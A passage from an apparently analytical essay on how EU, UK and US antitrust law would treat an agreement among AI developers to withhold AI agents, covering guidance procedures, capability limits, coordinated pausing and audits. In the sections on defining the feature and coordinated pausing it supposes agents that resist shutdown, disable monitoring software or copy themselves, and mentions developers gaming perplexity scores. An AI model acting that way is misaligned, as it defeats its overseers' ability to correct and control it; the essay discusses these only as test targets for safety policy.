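The appliance makers could ask for permission in advance. Firms then notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant an exemption under what is now Article 101(3). Regulation 1/2003 ended that system on May 1, 2004. Since then, an agreement has been lawful from the start if it meets the four conditions and unlawful if it doesn't, with no prior decision needed. Companies and their lawyers have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and they find out whether they were right only if an authority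 or a customer challenges it.

In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, but that the European Commission has no such waiver to grant and nobody had asked it for one by September 12, 2026.

Developers could still ask the Commission for informal guidance. Under a notice it revised in 2022, the Commission can issue guidance letters on novel or unresolved questions, and an agreement to renounce AI agents would surely be novel. In July 2025 it issued letters about a plan by port terminals to buy electric equipment and about carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licenses together. In April 2020, when hospitals were short of medicines for COVID-19 patients, it also sent a letter allowing generic drug makers to coordinate to increase supply. The AI developers would instead be asking for permission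 to reduce supply.

A guidance letter would make a fine from the Commission less likely, but it would not bind national courts, so a customer could still sue for damages. The Commission can also decline to issue a letter, and it will not assess a purely hypothetical plan. It can declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires this, but companies have no right to demand such a declaration. Farmers are better off here too, since they can request a formal opinion under Article 210a and should receive it within four months.

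Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (September 16, 2026) reported that the Commission president had echoed developers' calls for pacing. Her support is politically useful to them, but it does not make an agreement lawful. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice distinguished laws that leave firms no room to compete from official encouragement, under which firms remain responsible for what they do.

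Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that enforcers may not share the developers' view that competition makes AI riskier. If competition reduces the risks of AI, an agreement to compete less could increase them. The developers would have to rebut this argument before they could claim any safety benefit under Article 101(3). According to the same report, a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

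### The United Kingdom

Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has applied its own Competition Act 1998, which contains a very similar prohibition and the same four conditions for an exemption. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies almost £78 million over the recycling claims on the same day that the Commission acted. The CMA would probably start from much the same position as the Commission in assessing the four developers' agreement.

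The CMA is more generous on one point, because its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets firms that want to fight climate change count the benefit to all British consumers, not only to those who buy the product. That is close to the method the Commission used for washing machines. If the CMA extended it to AI safety, the British equivalent of the developers' €10 billion example would pass. But the CMA made this concession because climate change is an exceptional threat, and it limited the guidance to environmental aims. Developers would have to persuade it that advanced AI is a comparable threat.

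The Act also allows British ministers to exclude a particular agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", a power the Commission does not have. They used it in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A minister who took the danger from AI seriously could make a similar order for the model agreement, and no court would then have to decide whether subscribers received a fair share of the benefit. The order would protect the developers only under British competition law, so the Commission could still act against them if they withdrew the same products in the EU.

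## Drafting the agreement to reduce the legal risk

The four developers can change their contract to reduce the legal risk. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The model agreement has no trigger and ends only after five years. It also leaves open who checks compliance and what the penalty for a breach is, so suppose that the four firms inspect one another and that any firm in breach pays the other three a fine.

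A lawyer redrafting the agreement has to decide what the developers give up, who joins, when the restraint starts and ends, who verifies it, what happens after a breach, and what the firms learn about one another. The terms that would make the agreement work are often the ones that would most help a plaintiff challenge it.

### Defining the feature

A ban on whole categories of product is the easiest to police, because nobody has to argue about how dangerous each product is. But it also covers harmless products, which weakens the developers' position under both American and European law. A narrower ban needs a test for which products the developers would withdraw.

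To test for agency, inspectors could give a product a task, end the user's session, block the obvious way of finishing the task and see whether the product finds another. They could also record how long it works before asking a person to confirm a step, which the contract could limit to one hour. Neither test would show whether the system learns from feedback, which Butlin and colleagues' definition of agency requires. To test that, inspectors would have to change which actions succeed and see whether the system's choices change over many attempts.

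A bigger difficulty is that a customer can add agency after buying the product. A short program can send an assistant's answer back to it as its next instruction, so that it works through a long task on its own. Customers will build their own agents if the contract covers only products that developers sell as agents, but extending it to every model that customers could use in this way would include most of the assistants that the developers want to keep selling.

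Embodiment in the everyday sense is easy to test, because inspectors only have to check whether the software's output moves a machine without a person in between. That test also covers robot vacuum cleaners and automatic brakes, so the contract would need limits on force, speed or movement near people. Embodiment in the scientific sense is harder to test. Inspectors could reverse the steering of an avatar in a virtual world and see how quickly the system adjusts. A quick adjustment would suggest that the system models the effects of its own outputs, but trial and error might produce the same result.

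Neither agency nor embodiment is dangerous in itself. A test for danger would check whether a system resists being shut down, disables the software that monitors it, or copies itself to another computer. Developers could tie a ban to safety much more easily if it covered products that fail such a test than if it covered everything that works overnight.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different approach in November 2026, which was to limit how capable a model may be overall, as measured by a score. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens,

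log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it).

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. He also proposes "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

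On November 30 the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal for the whole industry. They want developers to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal's vagueness would also make it hard for a plaintiff to say what anyone had promised. But plaintiffs could quote the statement in OpenAI's own post, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, that "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps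 prevent a concentration of power".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own scores and described the plan as one that labs could adopt "individually". This would avoid an agreement if each lab really chose its own limit.

Kaplan also had three objections to perplexity as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

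- *It misses half of training.* Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but Anthropic's internal index of capability put them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
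- *Developers can game it.* They can change the training method so that the score gets worse and the model does not.
- *It could make AI more dangerous.* Developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions.

Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to the share of model-building work that AI does and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

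Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their scores are 0.77 and 0.59. Under a limit of 0.68, the second developer would have to stop while the first carried on. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but everyone would still have to use the same passage. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private codebase, so rivals could not repeat the measurement.

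Cotra and Denain also found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If the best model were 0.05 from an agreed limit, developers would take more than two years to reach it at the old pace and about four months at the new one. Developers signing the agreement therefore could not know how soon they would have to stop.

Under antitrust law, a shared ceiling on capability resembles the German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tank sizes, whereas a minimum safety standard leaves every company free to exceed it. A model's perplexity also wouldn't help the four developers identify agents or robots, since the same pretrained model can run a plain assistant or an agent.

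### A renunciation by robot makers

Another way to narrow a promise is to give up one use of a product. In an open letter on October 6, 2022, for example, the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots or the software we develop" or help others do so. They said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and look for technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

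The letter is a renunciation because it has no end date and no condition for resuming. But customers lost very little, since they could still buy every robot the companies made. The companies also argued that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. American courts can recognize protecting that kind of trust as a benefit, and the argument is more plausible for robots than for AI agents, because a shooting by one company's robot dog could frighten every company's customers.

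No competition authority has publicly challenged the pledge, but that doesn't prove it was lawful. Authorities have limited staff, and few buyers had reason to complain. Military customers could still buy from Ghost Robotics, an American company that had not signed and whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle at a trade show in 2021.

The pledge has not kept weapons off the signatories' robots. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model, and in 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed similar robots carrying rifles during an exercise in Cambodia. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. A buyer can attach a gun after the sale, and the pledge did not provide for inspections or penalties. Boston Dynamics has since supported a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots.

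### Who joins

An agreement to keep a product off the market works only if nearly every capable developer joins. Felstead reports that Anthropic's conditions for a pause include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". But a small group faces less risk under competition law, because it does less harm to customers.

Until December 2024, American guidelines offered some legal assurance to groups with no more than 20% of a market, and to research collaborations if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside them. If each of the four developers has 20% of sales, any two of them together exceed the 20% limit. Felstead doubts that either rule would have helped collaborations between leading AI labs. The European safe harbor has a similar market-share limit for sustainability standards that significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

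The developers can reduce the legal risk by letting any competitor join on the same terms, so that nobody can accuse them of excluding rivals, and by letting any member leave at short notice. They should not put pressure on outsiders. If the four asked chip suppliers to stop serving developers that still sold agents, the ban would be far more effective, but they would be organizing a boycott as well as restricting output.

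### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal for starting and ending a restraint is *Coordinated pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or auditors acting for them, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and does not publish related research.
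3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds in testing that its new office agent switches off the software that monitors it. A stops work on the agent, and B, C and D stop work on theirs. A's researchers find that the agent learned the behavior from a badly designed training task. They remove the task, retrain the agent and test it again. When the agent passes, all four developers resume work.

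Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | How it works | Felstead's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers make no commitment and pause, if at all, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable risk that a court treats it as an output restriction and condemns it per se |
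| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with one auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | More defensible, but one firm's failure still holds back another firm's output |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires testing and pausing | No violation, because developers are obeying the law |

The voluntary version carries the least legal risk of the three private ones, but it is also the least likely to work, for the same reasons that developers want an agreement at all. The legal risk in the other two comes mainly from the third step, which requires B to stop because A's agent failed, even if B has tested its own agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Without that step, A would lose customers to B whenever A reported a problem, so A would have a reason to test less carefully. The developers could reduce the legal risk by having A's failure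 trigger a new test of B's agent instead of a pause. B would then stop only if its own agent failed.

### Why a renunciation is harder to defend

Unlike an evaluation-triggered pause, a renunciation does not end when the danger has passed. The model agreement would require developers to keep agents off the market for its full five-year term even if they solved the safety problem in the first month, and a judge would ask what justified the restriction for the remaining 59 months.

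A renunciation also doesn't depend on a system crossing a threshold. Developers who pause after a failed test can show a court the test, the result and the product that failed, while those who renounce agents have only a general argument that agents are dangerous. That is close to the argument the Supreme Court refused to consider when the engineers made it.

An agreement not to sell AI agents also has no obvious narrower version. If a pause is too broad, the developers can raise the threshold or shorten the wait and still achieve most of what they wanted. People who object to agents because nobody knows the agents' moral status cannot compromise so easily, because an agreement that leaves half of the agents on sale achieves only half of what they want.

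This could in theory help the developers in an American court, because plaintiffs might not find a less restrictive way to achieve a purely moral aim. But the court would consider less restrictive alternatives only if the developers had first shown a benefit to competition, and a moral aim does not count as one.

### Who verifies it

Rivals would be the most expert inspectors because their engineers know where another developer might hide an agent, but they would also see each other's unreleased products. An outside auditor avoids this problem. Felstead thinks the auditor would help the developers argue for the rule of reason if it were independent, used objective tests and had no discretion over the result.

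Signing separate contracts with the auditor does not remove the agreement among the developers. If each signs knowing that the other three have accepted the same terms, a court could compare them with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. The auditor could also be fined. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines of €348,000 on a Swiss consultancy that sold no plastic additives itself but had organized meetings for a cartel of additive makers and supplied them with sales figures.

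Another option is for each developer to hire its own auditor and publish the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

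This is good antitrust practice, because rivals learned little about Anthropic's methods. But it is weaker proof for those rivals, who would have to give up a profitable product based on conclusions they could not check. They might accept this if several auditors reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. More evaluators would make the findings more credible, but would also expose the company's secrets to more people.

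Governments can also arrange for checks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Competitors that all promise to have audits can still sell what they like, so such a promise carries much less legal risk than the model agreement, but it also doesn't keep any agent off the market.

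The developers could appoint a panel of outside experts to settle disputes over failed tests. The panel would see the evidence in confidence and decide only whether the auditor applied the published test correctly. A panel that could decide how long the industry should wait would look much more like the management of a cartel.

### What happens after a breach

In the earlier two-firm example, where buyers care a lot about the features, a firm that secretly breaks a safety pact gains $3 billion a year ($14 billion instead of $11 billion). A fine larger than that gain would remove the temptation.

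Fines are legally dangerous, however. In the 1930s, American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, fined members who supplied those shops and held its own trials. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court found the scheme unlawful and called the guild an "extra-governmental agency". A fine may also be unenforceable, because a court that finds the agreement illegal is unlikely to make anyone pay it.

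A milder penalty is to let the other firms go back to selling the features. Each firm's position is then worth $10 billion a year again. A firm that cheats gains $3 billion for every year it goes undetected, and loses $1 billion for every year that remains after the others find out. With five years left in the agreement, cheating doesn't pay if the auditor discovers it within 15 months. With one year left, the limit is three months. A short agreement is easier to defend in court than a long one, but it needs more frequent inspection.

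The auditor could also withdraw a developer's certificate and announce the breach. If the developer had falsely told customers that it sold no agents that failed the test, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The penalty would then come from a public consumer protection authority, and the other developers would have no part in setting it.

### What the firms learn about each other

Effective verification produces information that competitors should not exchange. An inspector who looks for hidden agents will see release dates, customer lists and research plans. B would learn that A has a powerful model close to release even from a bare notice that the model has failed. Felstead also warns that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer commercially sensitive information.

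The usual solution is an information firewall. The auditor's staff see the evidence, sign confidentiality agreements and agree not to work for a rival developer for a fixed period. The developers receive only a result. In the coordinated pausing scheme, a notice could read, "A model of this type disabled its monitoring; run test 12 on similar models." It would omit the developer's name, the product and the planned launch date. In a scheme with only four members, the others might still guess whose model had failed, particularly if its developer suddenly postponed a launch.

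American agencies once had a rule of thumb for exchanges of price and cost information, written for health care but widely used in other industries. An outside party had to manage the exchange, the figures had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data behind any statistic. The agencies withdrew it in 2023. Four AI developers would have been too few to qualify, and a warning about a dangerous model cannot wait three months. The developers could publish the warning instead, so that customers and outsiders received it at the same time as other developers. Publishing can help competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged when he wrote that OpenAI's perplexity scores would give them "a clearer picture of where we stand".

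### Standards bodies and *Allied Tube*

The developers could also ask a standards body to write the rules. Such bodies already set safety requirements for wiring, elevators and medical devices, usually through committees on which makers, buyers and independent experts all vote. A standard for AI agents might specify how quickly an agent must stop on command and what records it must keep. Felstead suggests exploring whether a shared auditor could serve as a standards body, because a federal statute gives these bodies some protection.

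Courts are generally sympathetic to safety standards, but they also consider a standard's effects. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products".

That case was about the tubes that protect electrical wires in buildings. Most were steel, and Indian Head made a cheaper plastic version. Indian Head asked the National Fire Protection Association to include plastic tubes in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. An expert panel approved the proposal, but the association's members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubes, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Organizers directed them with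 walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows even when the aim is to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. Staying within the association's rules did not protect the steel companies. The Court added that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

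An AI standards body would face the same danger. A developer whose agents sell badly would gain from a standard that excluded everyone's agents, and four companies with 80% of sales could easily send enough employees to win a vote. The body would need limits on how many votes developers hold, seats for customers and outside experts, and written reasons for its decisions based on test results.

Even a fair procedure would not turn a renunciation into a technical standard. In *Golden Bridge Technology v. Motorola* (2008), a company sued after telecommunications firms voted to remove its patented technology, an optional feature, from a mobile phone standard. A federal appeals court ruled for the firms because the evidence did not exclude the possibility that each had decided independently. Developers who sign the model agreement could not claim to have decided independently, because each has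 promised the others not to sell the feature.

### The redrafted model agreement

The redraft below keeps the parts of the original that a safety test can support.

| Clause | Original | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | All AI that pursues goals across sessions without step-by-step instruction, and all AI that controls a physical body | Only those products that fail a published test for resisting shutdown, disabling monitoring or, in robots, failing to stop near people |
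| Parties | Four developers with 80% of sales | Any developer, on the same terms; no pressure on outsiders |
| Start | On signature | When a product fails the test |
| Effect on the others | All four stop selling | They test similar products within 30 days and stop selling only those that fail |
| End | After five years | When the product passes a new test; the whole agreement lapses after one year unless each firm separately decides to renew |
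| Verification | The firms inspect one another | An independent auditor inspects every month; outside experts settle disputes |
| Breach | A fine, paid to the other three | The auditor announces the breach and withdraws a certificate; the others may leave |
| Information | All four see the inspection reports | The auditor publishes the type of failure and the test to run, without names, plans or dates |

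The new feature clause makes the biggest difference to customers. Suppose the developers sell 20 agents and robots between them. The original would keep all 20 off the market for 60 months, a loss of 1,200 product-months. If three products a year failed the test and each took four months to repair, customers would lose 60 product-months over five years under the redraft, or 5% as much. The office agent would stay on sale if it passed, and the household robot could launch next year if it reliably stopped when a child walked in front of it.

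The clause on the other developers' products removes most of the protection against a race. When A's agent fails, B can keep selling and take A's customers, so A has a reason to avoid finding faults. Monthly inspections by the auditor restore some of the lost incentive to find them, and they meet the three-month deadline that a one-year agreement needs at the start. No inspection schedule is frequent enough in the last few weeks of the term, when a firm that doesn't intend to renew has little to lose.

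The developers give up very little by opening the agreement to everyone, or by dropping the fine, which they probably could not have collected. They give up more by keeping the inspection reports from the members, because each member has to trust an auditor's result without seeing the evidence, and one that suspects a rival can only ask for another inspection.

An American judge would still see an agreement between leading competitors not to sell certain products. The judge would be less likely to apply the per se rule, because the agreement now works like a safety standard and leaves most of the market alone. Under the rule of reason, the developers could argue that the test helps customers choose reliable products. Plaintiffs would reply that publishing the results would help customers just as much without taking anything off the market. The developers' best answer is that an unsafe agent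 can harm people who never bought it, but a judge may refuse to consider that answer because of the engineers' case.

In Europe, the redraft resembles the appliance makers' agreement, in which manufacturers also withdrew products based on a measurement. The redraft has a reasonable chance of meeting the Commission's conditions for a sustainability standard if the Commission accepts AI safety as a sustainability aim and agrees that the withdrawals do not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

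The redraft does not help developers who wanted to avoid making systems of uncertain moral status. An agent can stop on command, leave its monitors running and pass every other safety test without anyone knowing whether it is conscious. Butlin and colleagues' indicators of consciousness have no failing score, so the developers could not add consciousness to the published test.

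## Asking United States authorities for clearance under existing law

The four developers could ask federal officials about their agreement before they sign it. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing procedures offer different degrees of protection. The Justice Department and the FTC can each say whether they would challenge a plan, and a federal statute reduces the damages that members of a research venture may have to pay. None of these procedures would make an unlawful agreement lawful. The redrafted agreement, under which developers withdraw only products that fail a published safety test, would fare much better under all of them than the original.

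### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division tells firms whether it currently intends to challenge something they plan to do. Under the department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the developers would send the head of the Division a written request with the contract, all relevant data and an account of any oral understandings. They would have to answer follow-up questions, and the Division could also investigate on its own.

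All four developers would have to sign the request, because a letter applies only to firms that joined in asking for it. The redraft lets any developer join on the same terms, but the first four's letter would not cover a fifth developer that joined later.

The Division considers only proposed conduct, so the developers would have to ask before starting. It may refuse to consider a request. It can still sue after a favorable reply, but it says that when firms had disclosed everything, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared. That record may be the best reason for executives worried about prison to apply.

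The process is also public. When the Division replies, it releases the request and its letter, and within 30 days it releases the supporting documents. The developers could ask the Division to delay releasing some of these documents by showing, for example, that publication would harm their dealings with customers or competitors. They could withdraw the request at any time, but the Division could keep the documents and use them for any governmental purpose.

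According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), the program had been inactive since 2021, and a senior Division official, Dina Kallay, announced on July 8, 2026 that it would restart. The Division had issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year. In a 2013 letter, it said it had no present intention to challenge a joint venture that would be the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. A large market share therefore does not rule out a favorable letter, although that venture would supply a service, whereas the four developers would withdraw some of theirs.

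The Division used to reply within three to six months, and Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could make the wait longer. The redrafted agreement lapses after one year, so a six-month wait would be half the length of the agreement. AI may also improve enough during the wait to make the facts in the request out of date. The Division can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

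The Division can also withdraw a letter years after issuing it. A&O Shearman's *DOJ withdraws longstanding business review letter issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* describes one such withdrawal, from a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. It came after the president signed an executive order in December 2025 directing other agencies to investigate that industry. AI policy is at least as political, and a five-year agreement would last longer than a presidential term.

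### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. Firms again describe a proposed course of action in writing, and they must identify themselves because the FTC does not answer hypothetical questions. The commissioners can issue a formal opinion if a question is substantial or novel and has no clear precedent, or if it is of significant public interest. FTC staff can answer other requests. The rules set no deadline for a response. The FTC publishes both the request and its advice, except for confidential material.

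A formal opinion protects firms better than a business review letter in one respect. The commissioners can change their minds, but they promise not to proceed against a firm for what it did while relying on their advice in good faith, as long as it disclosed all relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. A staff opinion carries no such promise, and neither kind of opinion binds the Justice Department.

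The developers' main difficulty would be the FTC's practice of declining questions that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing. The FTC could easily read the contract, but if the developers wanted it to accept that their test identifies dangerous agents, it might have to study how those agents behave, which few people outside the companies could do.

Firms cannot apply to both agencies and keep the more favorable answer. The Department of Justice explains that when either agency receives such a request, it seeks clearance from the other, so that only one handles it. Plaintiffs could also use a request to either agency in court. The *Buist* plaintiffs already treat Amodei's call for a waiver as an admission, and would probably treat a request for a letter the same way.

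### Notifying a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects firms by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts to carry out qualifying ventures. It does not protect informal understandings. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies.

Firms that also notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who the members are and what the venture is for. One of the agencies then publishes a short notice, normally within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the venture, and the rest of the filing stays confidential. The members must also report any change in membership within 90 days.

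After that, successful plaintiffs recover only their actual loss, interest and legal costs, not three times the loss. The limit applies to private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, including when they sue under similar state laws. In the earlier example of subscribers who overpaid, this would cut what the developers owe from $360 million to about $120 million a year.

The model agreement probably does not qualify, because the Act excludes agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of products, apart from some arrangements for what the venture itself produces. A promise not to sell agents restricts their marketing and provision. The Act also generally excludes promises to stay out of other research, so it would not protect the part of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme in which developers stop work on similar models.

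Joint research on how to test an agent fits the Act much better. The developers could write test tasks together, compare results and publish a method for detecting whether an agent disables its monitoring. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, has filed notifications under the Act. The four developers could do the same for their testing project, but a promise to withdraw products that failed would still expose them to treble damages.

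Felstead's suggestion that a shared auditor might serve as a standards body has a similar limit. If the auditor met the Act's requirements, which include an open process with a balance of interests, its liability for work on the standard and on certification could be limited to single damages instead of triple. That protection does not extend to competitors that help set the standard and stand to gain from a violation, so the developers might still owe triple damages.

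### The collaboration guidelines

Most firms never apply for a letter or file a notification. Their lawyers advise them from the agencies' published guidelines. In April 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which included the 20% safe harbor and the test of three other research efforts described earlier. As the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out, the safe harbor did not apply to agreements that were illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market study. Even four small developers with a combined 18% of sales could not have relied on it to protect an agreement to stop selling agents if the agencies had regarded that agreement as a plain output restriction.

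The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and did not replace them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* lists the four reasons they gave:

- The guidelines did not reflect more than two decades of later court decisions.
- They relied on outdated policy statements and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the statutes.
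- Their methods of analysis had not kept up with economics, business strategy and computer science.
- They did not address newer business practices and technologies, including AI.

ICLE disputes the second reason. It argues that the safe harbors never changed the law and only told firms which cases the agencies were unlikely to bring. That is correct, so the guidelines could never have protected anyone from a private lawsuit.

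On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026) that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked about subjects such as joint licensing, pricing algorithms and data sharing. The announcement did not mention AI safety, but some respondents did.

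The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors free markets, made the most direct request, asking for safe harbors for work on both AI security (attacks on a system) and AI safety (whether the system behaves as intended). It cited Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would deny protection to "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". Under Abbott's limits, the proposed safe harbor would cover joint testing but probably not the model agreement.

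ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% safe harbor and add a 25% safe harbor for research. If each of the four developers has 20% of sales, the 25% limit would let one of them work with an outsider that has up to 5%, but not with any of the other three. ICLE's proposals on information would help the developers more because those proposals do not depend on market share. They would let competitors pool data if an independent party ran the exchange, removed or combined identifying details, excluded current prices and output plans, and gave other firms access on equal terms.

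ICLE supports its case with two examples. A joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models they had already released. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The second example is better evidence that the law is holding firms back, because companies have commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from a rival even when they know that showing it would be lawful.

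The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) also wants the old safe harbors back. Its comments on AI are about whether competitors that use the same pricing software have agreed on prices. An agency could adopt everything ITIF requests about algorithms and still give developers no guidance on safety agreements.

In March, according to MLex, the acting head of the Antitrust Division said that the department was considering bringing back the withdrawn guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising them on July 1. The agencies had apparently published neither new guidelines nor a statement on AI safety by early December 2026. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, and one thought that prompt replies to requests for business review letters or advisory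 opinions would help.

### What guidance did for cybersecurity

The Justice Department and the FTC eased a similar worry with a joint policy statement in April 2014. Companies can help others by describing new kinds of cyberattack, but some feared that sharing this information with competitors would look like collusion. According to ICLE's summary of the statement, the agencies distinguish technical information about hacking methods, attack signatures and defenses from sensitive commercial information, and consider it unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

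Later that year the Antitrust Division applied the same reasoning in a business review letter to CyberPoint, a company planning a platform on which firms could report cyberattacks. Congress still added a statutory exemption for sharing such information in 2015. The 2014 statement remained in place after the collaboration guidelines were withdrawn in 2024.

The statement worked because a bank can't use a description of malicious software to work out what its competitor will charge for a loan. Much information about AI safety is equally harmless. The redraft's sample warning, for example, contains only a type of failure and a test to run. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks the 2014 statement is too narrow for such warnings, because it concentrates on technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses. AI developers also need to discuss "jailbreaks", which are prompts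 that get around a model's safeguards, and the deliberate corruption of training data.

A new statement could settle those questions in a few pages. The agencies could hardly use it to approve the next step, in which the developers stop selling products that fail the test. In 2014 the agencies explained why a kind of cooperation did little harm to competition, but here they would have to say that safety makes up for the harm. One expert on the Chamber of Commerce panel objected that such balancing is beyond the agencies' expertise and may conflict with the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case. The agencies choose their own cases, so they could still decide not to sue, but they could not promise that a judge would agree.

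### Who could still sue

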